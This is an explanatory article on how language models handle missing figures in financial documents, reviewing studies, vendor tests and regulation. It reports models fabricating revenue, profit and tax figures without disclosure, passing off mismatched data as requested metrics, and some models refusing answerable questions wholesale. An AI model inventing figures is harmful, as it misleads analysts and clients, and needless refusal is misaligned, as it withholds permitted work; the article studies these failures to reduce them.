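# Keeping language models to the supplied data in financial analysis: instructions, web search and invented figures

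## What it means to keep a model to the supplied data

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Financial analysts use these models to read company reports, extract figures, compute ratios and draft commentary. Often the analyst wants an answer based only on one set of documents, the *supplied data*, such as this quarter's report or a table of loan records. Keeping a model to the supplied data means that every figure in the answer either appears in those documents or follows from figures that do, and that the reader can see where the documents lack the information needed.

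Analysts try to keep a model to the supplied data with a *source restriction*, an instruction or technical setting that limits which evidence the model may use. Many add a *speculation ban*, an instruction not to guess or assume anything beyond that evidence.

A figure in a model's answer can have one of four origins. The model may have copied or computed it from the supplied data. It may come from *model memory*, which is what the model retains from training. For example, a model trained on years of business news can reproduce a large company's past revenue even if nobody put it in the prompt. The figure may also come from a search tool, which fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. Or it may be a guess, a number of the right kind and size with no source. A sentence such as "Revenue was 250 million" can read the same in all four cases.

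### A report with a missing revenue line

An invented company's quarterly report shows net profit of 12 million and shareholders' equity of 150 million, but the revenue line is missing. A note at the back lists revenue by business segment, and the segments total 240 million. The report gives neither operating profit nor interest expense. An analyst asks for return on equity (net profit divided by equity), net margin (net profit divided by revenue) and interest cover (operating profit divided by interest expense), using the report alone. Here is a bad answer beside a good one.

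| Ratio | Fabricated answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 8% | 8% for the quarter (12 / 150) |
| Net margin | 4.8%, on revenue of 250 million | 5% (12 / 240), using the total of the segment revenues because the revenue line is missing |
| Interest cover | 6 times, on operating profit of 18 million and interest of 3 million | Not computed: the report contains neither operating profit nor interest expense |

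The fabricated column is tidier and passes a quick plausibility check. Operating profit of 18 million less interest of 3 million leaves 15 million before tax, and tax at 20% reduces that to the reported 12 million. But operating profit of 20 million and interest of 5 million would also give 12 million, with interest cover of 4 instead of 6, so the reported profit cannot be used to tell which pair is right, if either is.

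A *fabrication* is a figure or fact presented as coming from the supplied data when it does not. The 250, the 18 and the 3 are all fabrications. The 5% margin is a *disclosed substitution* because the answer uses another figure from the supplied data in place of the missing one and makes this clear. The disclosure matters because the two figures may differ, and a reader who knows about the substitution can check. Segment revenues can include sales from one segment to another, which are excluded from the company's total. If 15 million of the 240 million were internal sales, revenue would be 225 million and the margin 5.3%.

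Without the disclosure, the same 5% would rest on an *unsupported assumption*, a premise that the answer depends on but that came from neither the user nor the supplied data. Here the premise is that the segment total equals revenue. Annualising return on equity can introduce another. Analysts usually quote the ratio for a full year, and multiplying the quarterly figure by four gives 32%, which is right only if the other three quarters earn the same profit on the same equity. An answer of just "32%" leaves that premise unstated. "About 32% a year, if every quarter matches this one" is a *labelled estimate*, a figure the model worked out from stated assumptions and marked as an estimate.

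The sound answer for interest cover is *abstention*, which means declining to give a figure because the supplied data do not support one. But declining to give return on equity because the report is incomplete would be a *false refusal*, since the report contains both figures needed to calculate it.

Fabrication is easy to confuse with an unsupported assumption, because an answer can contain only real numbers and still mislead. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Indian mutual funds in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*. A model asked for one fund's return can correctly report 14.72% or 13.97% a year over three years, depending on whether the investor bought directly or through a distributor. If the question doesn't include that detail, a model that gives one figure without stating this assumption is still using a real number, but it has guessed how the investor bought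 the fund.

In one test by Yadav and colleagues, a lookup tool returned a single, vaguely named record. Its "growth" field held the month's change in fund assets, but the models were asked for net inflow, the money investors put in minus what they took out. GPT-4.1 reported the growth figure as the net inflow, though it was 2.9 times the real one. Three models got 96 of 126 such answers wrong, compared with 7 of 126 when the records included every candidate figure, clearly labelled. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, was wrong in 38 of 126 on the vague records and mostly flagged the gap or asked about it. The researchers built these cases to provoke the failure, so the counts don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They do show that someone has to check what a number measures as well as trace it back to the data.

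### Faithfulness is not truth

An answer is *faithful* if it agrees with the supplied data, whether or not those data are true. Suppose the invented company earned 21 million, but a typist reversed the digits and typed 12 million in the report. A return on equity of 8%, calculated from the report, is then faithful but false. If a model used the correct profit from memory and answered 14%, it would be right about the company, but the answer would not be faithful because it disagrees with the report.

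The analyst still has good reason to want the 8%, because a colleague can trace it to a line in the supplied data, find the misprint and correct it once for every ratio that uses it. The 14% came from the model's memory, so there is no source to check, and the next figure recalled that way may be out of date or belong to another company.

The usual word for these errors, "hallucination", can mean either that an output is false or that the supplied data doesn't support it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, uses it in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) for inaccurate or misleading output that a model presents as fact. By that definition, the invented revenue of 250 million would not be a hallucination if the real figure happened to be 250 million. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which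 presents a set of test questions built from American companies' annual filings, instead counts an answer as a hallucination if the evidence supplied with the question cannot establish it. An analyst working from a closed set of documents needs this second definition, because it rules out unsupported guesses even when they are correct.

### Why models fill gaps

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. It attributes the problem to two stages of training.

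In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any pretrained model can do the second task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V| / |E| − δ

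where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might plausibly write, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text. For facts such as birthdays there are hundreds of wrong statements for each right one, and δ tends to be small after pretraining, so the first term dominates. Spelling has patterns, so judging is easy and errors are few. Birthdays have none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text itself contains no errors. A small company's revenue for one quarter looks much more like a birthday than like spelling.

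Later training removes many of these errors, but the way models are tested encourages guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never does worse on average. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing.

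*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject the improvement.

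Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing the missing revenue figure correctly should then abstain, as it should under any penalty above a ninth of a point.

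The arithmetic of the incentive is hard to dispute, and later work addresses more directly whether it explains what models actually do. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the damage is greatest where a benchmark doubles as training material. When developers train a model on school arithmetic problems and reward only a matching number, the model is never rewarded for declining to answer, and its habit of producing a number carries over to tasks where it should decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested the reverse by rewarding models for "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is fairly good evidence that incentives matter, although the experiments used mathematics problems rather than reports with missing lines.

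In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account. They argue that models of the current design only continue patterns of words and have no internal way to detect when their output departs from the facts. On their view, changing the rewards cannot remove the cause, and only an outside system that checks claims and forces the model to abstain can. As evidence they cite their own checker, which compared claims with a structured store of facts and blocked every false answer in their tests.

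This objection seems to me overstated as an account of gaps in a document, and the dispute loses much of its force there.

A model can tell whether the prompt contains a revenue line without knowing anything about the company. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves accept that a model can learn to abstain as one more pattern of words. Their advice to use an outside check holds up better than their theory, because the check is worth having whichever side is right about the cause.

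### What is at stake for a financial firm

Ratios feed into credit decisions, valuations and regulatory filings, where a wrong unit or period can do as much harm as a wrong number. Firm evidence on how many such errors get past review is scarce. Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams, surveyed its own users and published the results on 10 September 2026. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The headline presents that belief as fact, although many of the 62% had chosen the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Macabacus also has an interest in the result because it sells to the firms that would want better checks. The survey is better evidence of low confidence in current review than of an error rate.

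The law is clearer about who is responsible for an error. In February 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), amended its rules for intermediaries to cover artificial intelligence. SEBI's *(Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* make any regulated person or firm that uses AI tools "solely responsible" for the consequences, whether it built or bought the tools and however little it uses them. According to SCC Online (2025), a legal news service, this responsibility covers the security and integrity of investors' data, the output the firm relies on, and compliance with the law. A broker who passes on an invented interest cover ratio is therefore responsible for it, even if a supplier's software produced it.

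FINRA reaches a similar position without creating new duties. It stated in its December 2025 report that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, including the duty to run a reasonably designed system of supervision. Its member firms most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, work in which a model may guess a figure if a line is missing. The next edition came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms had by then reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA also warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little human involvement, can compound hallucinated errors. In the invented company's case, an agent that made up the 250 million in revenue could build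 a forecast and a valuation on it before anyone looked at the report.

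## What a model should do when a figure is missing, and what models do

An analyst who gives a model an incomplete report should decide beforehand how it should handle missing figures. The model can abstain, ask the analyst for the figure, substitute another figure from the supplied data and disclose the substitution, or give a labelled estimate based on stated assumptions. All four are honest, but each has a drawback. If the model abstains, someone has to fill the gap by hand. If it asks, the work stops until somebody answers, and nobody will be there to answer if the model is reading 400 loan files overnight. The reliability of a substitute depends on how closely it matches the missing figure, and that of an estimate depends on its assumptions.

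Yadav and colleagues rank these choices for questions about Indian mutual funds. An assistant should answer from the investor's own details if it has them. Otherwise, it should state which reading of the question it used and name any other reading that would change the answer by more than a small tolerance. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer, and decline if the data cannot answer the question. That order suits funds because a fund has only two plans, direct and through a distributor, and giving both returns takes one line. A missing revenue figure doesn't have a short list of possible values. Unless the report contains a substitute, the model has to estimate the figure, ask for it or leave it out.

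### Whether to estimate

Mateega, Georgescu and Tang (2025), in *FinanceQA*, argue that analysts cannot avoid estimating. Their test questions come from people who had worked at hedge funds, private equity firms or investment banks. Such analysts start with a question about a company, search the available documents and estimate what they cannot find. One of the test questions asks for the variable lease assets of the retailer Costco in 2023. Costco's annual report gives the cost of its variable leases but no matching asset, while for operating leases it gives both. An analyst would assume that assets and costs stand in the same proportion for both types of lease, so that

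variable lease assets = operating lease assets × (variable lease costs / operating lease costs)

and would note the assumption beside the result. Suppose operating lease assets are 2,500 million, operating lease costs 300 million and variable lease costs 150 million (invented figures). The estimate is then 1,250 million. If variable leases in fact carried half as much asset for each dollar of cost, it would be 625 million. Costco may never have measured the figure at all, since companies record certain variable lease costs simply as expenses. In that case no later filing will settle which estimate was better.

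The models that Mateega and colleagues tested were very bad at this. GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B answered between 2.2% and 4.3% of the assumption questions correctly, or one or two out of 46. Training GPT-4o further on 9,078 examples of financial reasoning raised its score from 2.2% to 15.2%, or seven out of 46. All the company questions concerned Costco, and these models are now two years old or more, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

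The marking was also strict. The prompt asked for "a concise answer", and an answer earned a point only if it matched the reference exactly. A model that made a different reasonable assumption, or replied that Costco doesn't report the figure, scored zero. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) questions this way of marking. It takes 137 spreadsheet models of 65 companies, two or three per company, that professionals built independently, and grades one professional's figures against another's. It compares revenue forecasts, share values and discount rates, allowing a margin of 5% for revenue and 10% for share value. It concludes that an expert's estimate can serve as a reference without being the truth.

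Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, take the opposite position. In their view, no single answer is justified when a question lacks a premise and different premises would lead to different answers. A rational professional withholds judgement until someone supplies the missing premise. A bond's value, for example, depends on the interest-rate outlook, so a model that picks an outlook on its own is answering a different question from the one it was given.

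The two positions overlap, since the Costco analyst notes the assumption and Dai and colleagues object mainly to models that fill the gap silently. They still disagree about whether a number should appear at all, and that depends largely on how the number is used afterward. A label can easily get lost. If someone copies 1,250 million into a spreadsheet without the sentence about lease ratios, a month later the estimate looks like a reported figure. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has a marking rule aimed at this problem. Under the rule, assumptions should be in one place, either at the start of the workbook or on their own sheet, and feed into the calculations from there. The labels, units and sources should let a reader check an input without tracing formulas.

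When the analyst wants an answer from the supplied data alone, the source of the inputs matters more than whether the result is an estimate. The Costco estimate uses three figures from the annual report and one assumption that a reader can change. Estimating revenue from a typical industry profit margin requires a number from outside the report, so it breaks the source restriction even if the estimate is labeled. A workable default would let the model estimate only when every input is in the supplied data and the assumption fits in a sentence beside the result. Otherwise, the model should give no figure and name the missing item. For a credit decision or a regulatory filing, the analyst may prefer to rule out estimates.

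### Whether to ask

Asking the user seems to be the best choice whenever someone is there to reply, but current models gain less from it than one would expect. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions in English and Chinese, each with two correct answers. For instance, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. The model could search the company's filing and put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who knew which figure was meant.

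When models asked questions, they usually asked about the right sort of detail but still mostly gave the wrong answer. The best score was 28.9% on the full set and 44% on a smaller sample. Of the 16 models, 11 did no better when they could ask questions than with search alone. But when Wang and colleagues put the intended reading into the prompt, the five models they tried this on scored between 90% and 95%. Forcing four rounds of questions made results worse, and GPT-5's score fell from 20.2% to 1.5%.

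The set-up probably exaggerates the problem. A real analyst would reply "the whole company" instead of "no", and people working under the same rules got only 30% of a sample of 50 right. Still, an analyst will do better to name the entity, the period and the accounting basis in the request than to wait for the model to ask.

### Six models and an incomplete AirAsia report

The test closest to an analyst's ordinary work is in JurisTech's *Best LLM Tools for Financial Analysis 2026* (2026). JurisTech, a software vendor, took a real quarterly report from the airline AirAsia, removed parts of the profit and loss statement and asked six models for key financial ratios, some of which needed the missing lines. A model passed if it recognised the gap and declined to invent a figure, and failed if it produced "any number" for data it had not been given. The table lists the models in JurisTech's order,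 from best to worst.

| Model | What it did | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Used revenue from the notes in place of the missing net sales line and disclosed this; reported missing values without a valid substitute as unavailable | Disclosed substitution and abstention |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Noted that parts of the document were blocked or missing; worked out some ratios from approximate substitutes, by an inconsistent method, and labelled them as estimates | Labelled estimate |
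| Kimi K2.5 | Correctly separated continuing from discontinued operations; extrapolated some figures on thin grounds; broke the convention for writing negative numbers | Estimate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gave revenue, net sales and operating income, all absent from the document, without qualification | Fabrication |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Invented financial figures and the names of executives | Fabrication |
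| GLM-5.1 | Invented the underlying figures and mixed full-year and quarterly numbers in one calculation | Fabrication |

JurisTech concludes that "four out of six leading AI models will fabricate financial data" when a document is incomplete, and that two of them do so confidently and without disclosure. Its own descriptions of the models' answers don't support either count. By those descriptions, three models fabricated figures, and all three did so confidently. If estimates also count as failures, as the pass rule implies, five models failed.

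JurisTech's ranking also reflects its view of the choices set out above. It treats GPT-5.4's substitution as the work of a good analyst and marks Claude down for estimating, although Claude labelled its estimates. Mateega and colleagues would presumably have marked Claude down only for the inconsistent method. JurisTech does suggest Claude and Kimi for internal research where the user wants the model to extrapolate and a person reviews the result.

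The article omits much of what a reader needs to interpret the failures. It shows the prompt only in screenshots, and its text neither quotes the wording nor mentions web search. It also doesn't report whether the "invented" figures matched AirAsia's published results, so the test can't show whether Gemini guessed. If Gemini's revenue figure matched the published one, the model had probably recalled it from training or found it on the web. The answer would then be true but unfaithful to the supplied data, and the remedy would be to keep the model from using memory and search. If the figure didn't match, Gemini probably guessed, and the remedy would be to make it acceptable for the model not to answer.

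All of JurisTech's reported results also come from one company's report. JurisTech tested only one prompt, so it is unclear whether a firmer instruction would have helped Gemini or a looser one would have hurt GPT-5.4. The benchmark includes handwriting, warped photocopies and blurred images, but JurisTech doesn't report separate results for these, and a misread number can look much like an invented one. JurisTech also has a commercial interest, since the article promotes its tool for comparing models.

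Later results suggest that the ranking depends more on the task than on the models. JurisTech's *Appendix* (2026), published in May, tested models on short questions that have no correct answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. JurisTech suggests that Gemini had trouble in the earlier test because the AirAsia report was long, but did not test that explanation. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tested models on 204 questions about a metric that the document did not contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided inventing evidence in 96.6% of cases, Qwen 3.6-Plus in 92.2% and GLM-5.1 in 87.2%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, reached 100%. So the three models that fabricated figures in JurisTech's April test usually handled a single missing metric correctly. A request for a whole set of ratios may make a model more likely to invent figures to fill every row, but GLM-5.1 still invented evidence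 about one time in eight when asked about a single metric.

### What RealFin counts as correct

A larger and more systematic experiment might be expected to settle how often models answer when they should not. Dai and colleagues began with 1,178 complete questions from study materials for two professional qualifications, the Chartered Financial Analyst exams in English and the accountancy exams in Chinese. They then wrote 842 revised questions by removing one or more premises, which brings the total to 2,020. Two annotators checked that each revised question still made sense and no longer had a single answer. The missing premises were of four kinds:

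- the economic background, such as the outlook for interest rates or inflation;
- the method that links the inputs to the answer, such as a valuation model or a way of calculating depreciation;
- limits set by a contract, such as a loan covenant or the order in which lenders get repaid;
- the governing standard, such as international or American accounting rules.

Five of the 15 models were general-purpose, five were specialised in finance and five were built for step-by-step reasoning. The abstract reports "consistent performance drops when key conditions are absent", but in the results tables most models scored higher on the revised set than on the original one. This was true of 13 of the 15 models on the English questions and 10 of 14 on the Chinese questions. GPT-5.1-mini's score rose from 80.6% to 89.0% in English but fell from 80.8% to 68.5% in Chinese.

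A higher score on the revised questions means more lucky or conventional guesses, and cannot show that a model noticed the missing premise. In the appendix, Dai and colleagues count an answer to a revised question as correct if it matches the original question's answer, even though the remaining premises no longer support it. A model therefore earns the point by guessing the missing premise as the exam's author would have. The prompt asked for capital letters only, with a reason and a confidence score, and offered no way to decline.

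One of their examples asks what an auditor should do on discovering a material misstatement caused by fraud, without specifying which auditing standard applies. GPT-5.1-mini failed to notice the missing standard in both English and Chinese. In English, it chose options B and C, apparently by assuming the international standard, and earned the point. In Chinese, it chose all four options with a confidence of 91 out of 100 and earned nothing.

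The two sets of questions also differ in ways other than the missing premise. One original question asks which statement about a bond's return is right when its yield falls by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The revised version asks how far the yield will fall, and the accepted answer is 25. Some revised questions seem answerable as written. One asks what structure a partnership needs for "pass-through" taxation, in which the business pays no income tax. The accepted answer, taxation at the level of the individual partners, is close to the definition of the term.

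Dai and colleagues got better evidence from a further version of the test, in which they replaced the retained answer with "none of the above" so that a conventional guess no longer earned a point. The average score of the five general-purpose models fell from 88% to 66% in English and from 81% to 40% in Chinese. These models often chose another unsupported answer when the usual one was unavailable.

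Choosing "none of the above" doesn't prove that a model understood the problem. For eight models, Dai and colleagues also checked whether the stated reason identified the missing premise. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right option in 89.1% of the English questions but gave the right reason in only 20.7%. Fin-R1-7B, a much smaller model trained for financial reasoning, had the best record, with 84.5% and 42.5%. These results call for some caution because three models have exactly the same scores with and without the "none of the above" option, to a hundredth of a point and in both languages, which would be a strange coincidence between separate runs. Still, the low scores for reasons support making the model name the missing item whenever it abstains. A reader can easily check "Not computed: no interest expense in the report" against the report, unlike a bare "not available".

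### Forms that leave no room for a gap

The models in RealFin had to answer with a letter, and many financial tools require a value in every field. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured the effect of such a requirement on its own. In one test, Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting to a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, without giving them the text of any reply. Usman changed only the form of the answer.

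When answering in ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. It never did so when given a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" in each field. When the form required every field and didn't offer that option, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form every time and wrote an explanation instead, which is honest but would crash a program that expects a completed form. The nine smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gained little from the "insufficient evidence" option and still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials when they had it.

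The type of field also made a difference. When a support call had no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required customer-mood category in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation for the free-text field, where it wrote that none was available. Usman didn't test financial statements, but a required number for revenue has the same defect as the mood category, because neither leaves room for a caveat. A form for extracting figures should therefore accept "not in the supplied data" in every field and have a place for the reason. Its designer should also test whether the chosen model uses that option.

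### When a similar figure fills the gap

A missing figure is harder to notice when another figure is in its place. In Study 1 by Yadav and colleagues, where models mistook a change in fund assets for net inflow, the three main models were usually wrong when they had one vaguely named figure and seldom wrong when the data were fully labelled. They asked the user a question in only one of 162 answers based on a single ambiguous record, while GPT-6.1 Sol, the newer model, did so in 43 of 162.

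Such an error can reverse a conclusion. One question compared funds that hold large companies with the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2% and the record listed 7.6% for the index, so all nine answers reported that the funds had beaten the index. But the 7.6% excluded dividends. With dividends reinvested, as in the benchmark India's regulator requires, the index had returned 8.9%, more than the funds.

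Labelled data helped both by including the right figure and by naming figures clearly. To test the effect of names alone, the researchers gave three small models only the wrong figure, under an accurate name. When the figure belonged to a different company, fund or plan, or came from a different method, false labels fell from 42 to 10 of 54 answers. When it was closely related to the figure requested, such as the change in assets instead of net inflow, false labels barely fell, from 59 to 57 of 72. The models kept using the word in the question even though the record named the figure correctly. The researchers call the overall effect suggestive, but it is a reason not to rely on clear column headings alone. An analyst who wants net inflow should check that the table contains it.

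### Missing facts about the client or the law

The missing item can also be a fact about the investor, such as where they live. In Study 3, Yadav and colleagues tested agents that could look up an investor's profile, holdings and fund prices. One investor, an Indian living abroad, was selling a debt fund (one that invests in bonds and similar securities) at a gain of Rs. 52,835. Because the investor lives abroad, the law requires the fund to withhold 31.2% of the gain (30% tax plus a 4% levy on that tax), so the investor's bank receives Rs. 536,350. An agent that assumes the investor lives in India answers Rs. 552,835.

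The other investor, a resident, had already used part of the year's tax-free allowance for gains on shares. The correct tax was Rs. 26,145. Ignoring the earlier gains gave Rs. 18,345, and applying the rule that India replaced in July 2024 gave Rs. 23,516, neither of which is obviously wrong.

Older agents filled the gaps with defaults. When the researchers removed residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never flagged the gap. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended before July 2024, applied the old tax rule. When the profile did contain the decisive fact, Gemini looked it up in all 10 runs if it was required to supply it, but in only 1 of 10 if a tool description merely mentioned it. But when residency was missing from the profile, Gemini filled in the required field with "resident", much as the models in Usman's test filled in the mood of a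 crowd.

Models also did not always use the facts they found. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini looked up the investor's foreign residence every time, but in 14 of them it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that assumed residence in India. With a checklist, GPT-4.1 looked up the decisive facts in all 10 runs but got none of the answers right. For the resident investor, adding the current tax rule to the prompt raised its score from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. When a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, GPT-4.1 repeated the outdated result in all five runs. An analyst who restricts a model to supplied data therefore has to supply the rules and the dates they take effect, as well as the numbers.

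The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 because both had failed in trial runs, and they used only two cases, so these counts show how the failure happens but don't measure how common it is. Two newer agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much better. They looked up the decisive fact without being told to and answered both cases correctly in all 20 runs, though that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%. The fact was also available in every run, so the results don't show what these agents would do with a profile that lacked it.

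## Writing the instruction: what a ban on speculation changes

An instruction meant to keep a model to the supplied data can have up to four parts: a source restriction, a ban on speculation, permission to abstain from giving a figure, and a format for what the model writes in its place. An instruction with only a source restriction, such as "use only this report", doesn't specify what the model should do about interest cover when the report doesn't give the interest expense needed to calculate it.

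Here is a sample for the invented company whose report lacks a revenue line. It has a fifth line to guard against false refusals.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Source restriction | Use only the attached report. Do not use figures you remember or anything from the web. |
| Speculation ban | Do not guess a missing figure. Do not rely on a premise that the report does not state, unless you write it beside the result. |
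| Permission to abstain | If the report does not support a figure, leave it out. That is a correct answer. |
| Format for gaps | In place of the figure, write "Not computed" and name the missing item. If you use another figure from the report instead, name both. |
| Duty to answer | Compute every ratio whose inputs are in the report, even if other parts of the report are missing. |

A model that follows this instruction should give the sound answers from the earlier example, including the net margin based on the segment revenues. The speculation ban has an exception because a flat "make no assumptions" would also rule out the segment total, and with it a margin that a reader can check. An analyst may want the flat ban for a regulatory filing, and can delete the exception.

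The evidence for these parts is uneven. Researchers have compared prompts with and without permission to abstain, and Usman's experiment compared forms with and without a place to record a gap. Many tests include a source restriction, but usually in every condition, so they measure how well models obey it but not what it adds. The speculation ban has the least evidence because it nearly always appears in the same sentence as permission to abstain.

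### "Answer truthfully and honestly"

In May 2026 JurisTech (2026), the vendor behind the AirAsia comparison, ran the best-known finance test of cautious wording, putting 45 multiple-choice questions to eight models. The first 15 were general-knowledge questions with correct answers, included to prime the models to answer. The other 30, half on science and half on finance, had only wrong options. Each model was given the whole set twice, once under the words "Answer questions:" and once under "Answer truthfully and honestly these multiple choice questions:". Neither prompt banned speculation or restricted the models to a source. The ratings, from best to worst, are Very Good, Good, Fair, Bad, Poor and Very Bad.

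| Model | "Answer questions" | "Answer truthfully and honestly" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Fair | Very Good | Up two |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fair | Good | Up one |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Bad | Fair | Up one |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very Good | Very Good | None |
| Grok 4.20 | Good | Good | None |
| Mimo V2.5 Pro | Very Bad | Very Bad | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Very Good | Good | Down one |
| GLM-5.1 | Bad | Poor | Down one |

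JurisTech concludes that prompt wording is a control worth having but not a complete safeguard. The table supports even less than that. Of the five models whose results changed, three moved in one direction and two in the other, which is the most even split possible with five models. If each were as likely to go up as down, chance alone would always produce a split at least this uneven (sign test, p = 1.0), so the test shows no general effect.

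The result doesn't rule out an effect either, because p would have been 0.06 even if all five models had improved. GPT-5.4's two-grade jump may well be real, but JurisTech reports no repeated runs to distinguish a one-grade change from chance.

One of the two declines also depends on how JurisTech ordered its grades. It ranks "Bad", for a model that frequently relies on unsupported assumptions, above "Poor", for a model that acknowledges missing data but still gives many unsupported answers. GLM-5.1 went from Bad to Poor because it admitted gaps more often but still offered "likely intended" answers. Many analysts would count that as a small improvement, since readers at least learn that data is missing. That would make four improvements and one decline, which is still weak evidence (p = 0.38).

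The models graded each other's answers with the names hidden, and another model, which JurisTech calls the Chairman, compiled the grades. JurisTech reports no human check. It gives one grade for the whole set, so readers cannot separate the finance results from the science results.

The sample finance question could be hard to mark. In it, a user wants the return on equity of a food stall that makes $3,200 a month after an investment of $15,000, and in which the user's three brothers have a share. The stall's return on equity doesn't depend on how the family divides it, although JurisTech considers the question unanswerable partly because it omits the user's percentage. The missing information that matters is whether the $3,200 is profit or sales. If it is profit, the return is 256% a year ($38,400 / $15,000). A model that answered "256%, if the $3,200 is profit" would be giving a labelled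 estimate, and graders could reasonably disagree about how to mark it.

The test did little to measure false refusals, because the only answerable questions were about general knowledge. A model could refuse every finance question without analysing it and still do well. Grok 4.20 declared all the science and finance questions unanswerable without going through them, and was rated Good both times. JurisTech also notes that Gemini was slightly too strict on questions that allowed a partial calculation.

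JurisTech advises banks to use a system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places ahead of the user's messages) that requires truthful answers, bans speculation and has the model refuse when information is missing. This is sensible, but JurisTech's experiment didn't test such a prompt. The models had no documents to work from, and the wording "truthfully and honestly" doesn't specify whether an openly stated assumption is acceptable. Claude Opus 4.7 filled gaps with what JurisTech calls "textbook defaults" under the neutral wording and still offered guesses under the truthful one, which a model can do without being dishonest.

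### Making the model compare the data with the question

A more specific instruction has a larger and better measured effect. Yadav and colleagues tested a "data-match check" on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, using the vaguely named fund records described earlier. The prompt made the model state what the question required and what each data field measured before answering.

| Result on 53 vague records | Without the check | With the check |
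|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 | 9 |
| Questions back to the user | 1 | 33 |
| Plainly correct answers | 11 | 0 |

Wrong answers fell on 14 of the 18 underlying questions and rose on none, but the model achieved this mostly by asking instead of answering. Four of the questions came with a record that held the right figure, and the 11 lost answers were probably to those four.

When the records were clearly labelled and included every candidate figure, the check did not help. Wrong answers went from 8 to 9, and the model still asked the user a question in 21 of 53 cases. On the vague records, 29 of the 53 responses with the check were appropriate, up from 12. Always asking, without looking at the data, would have been appropriate in 41. So the check made the model more cautious without making it much better at telling when caution was necessary. Whether the check is worth using depends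 on how much trouble an unnecessary question causes, which differs between a chat with a client and a batch of loan files.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the check needs a rule that lets the model answer when the data match. The last line of the sample instruction is such a rule, though they did not test one.

Two gentler changes had no visible effect. Rewriting the questions to name the field they needed left wrong answers almost unchanged, at 130 of 558 instead of 131. Removing the line "If data is provided, use it" from the prompt didn't reduce the number of mislabelled figures. This is a little surprising, since the line seems to encourage models to use whatever data is there, but they apparently did so without it.

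### Permission to say "I don't know"

Research outside finance gives a better idea of what permission to abstain can do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions lack a necessary fact, some rest on a false premise and some have no known answer. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems, much as JurisTech deleted lines from the AirAsia report.

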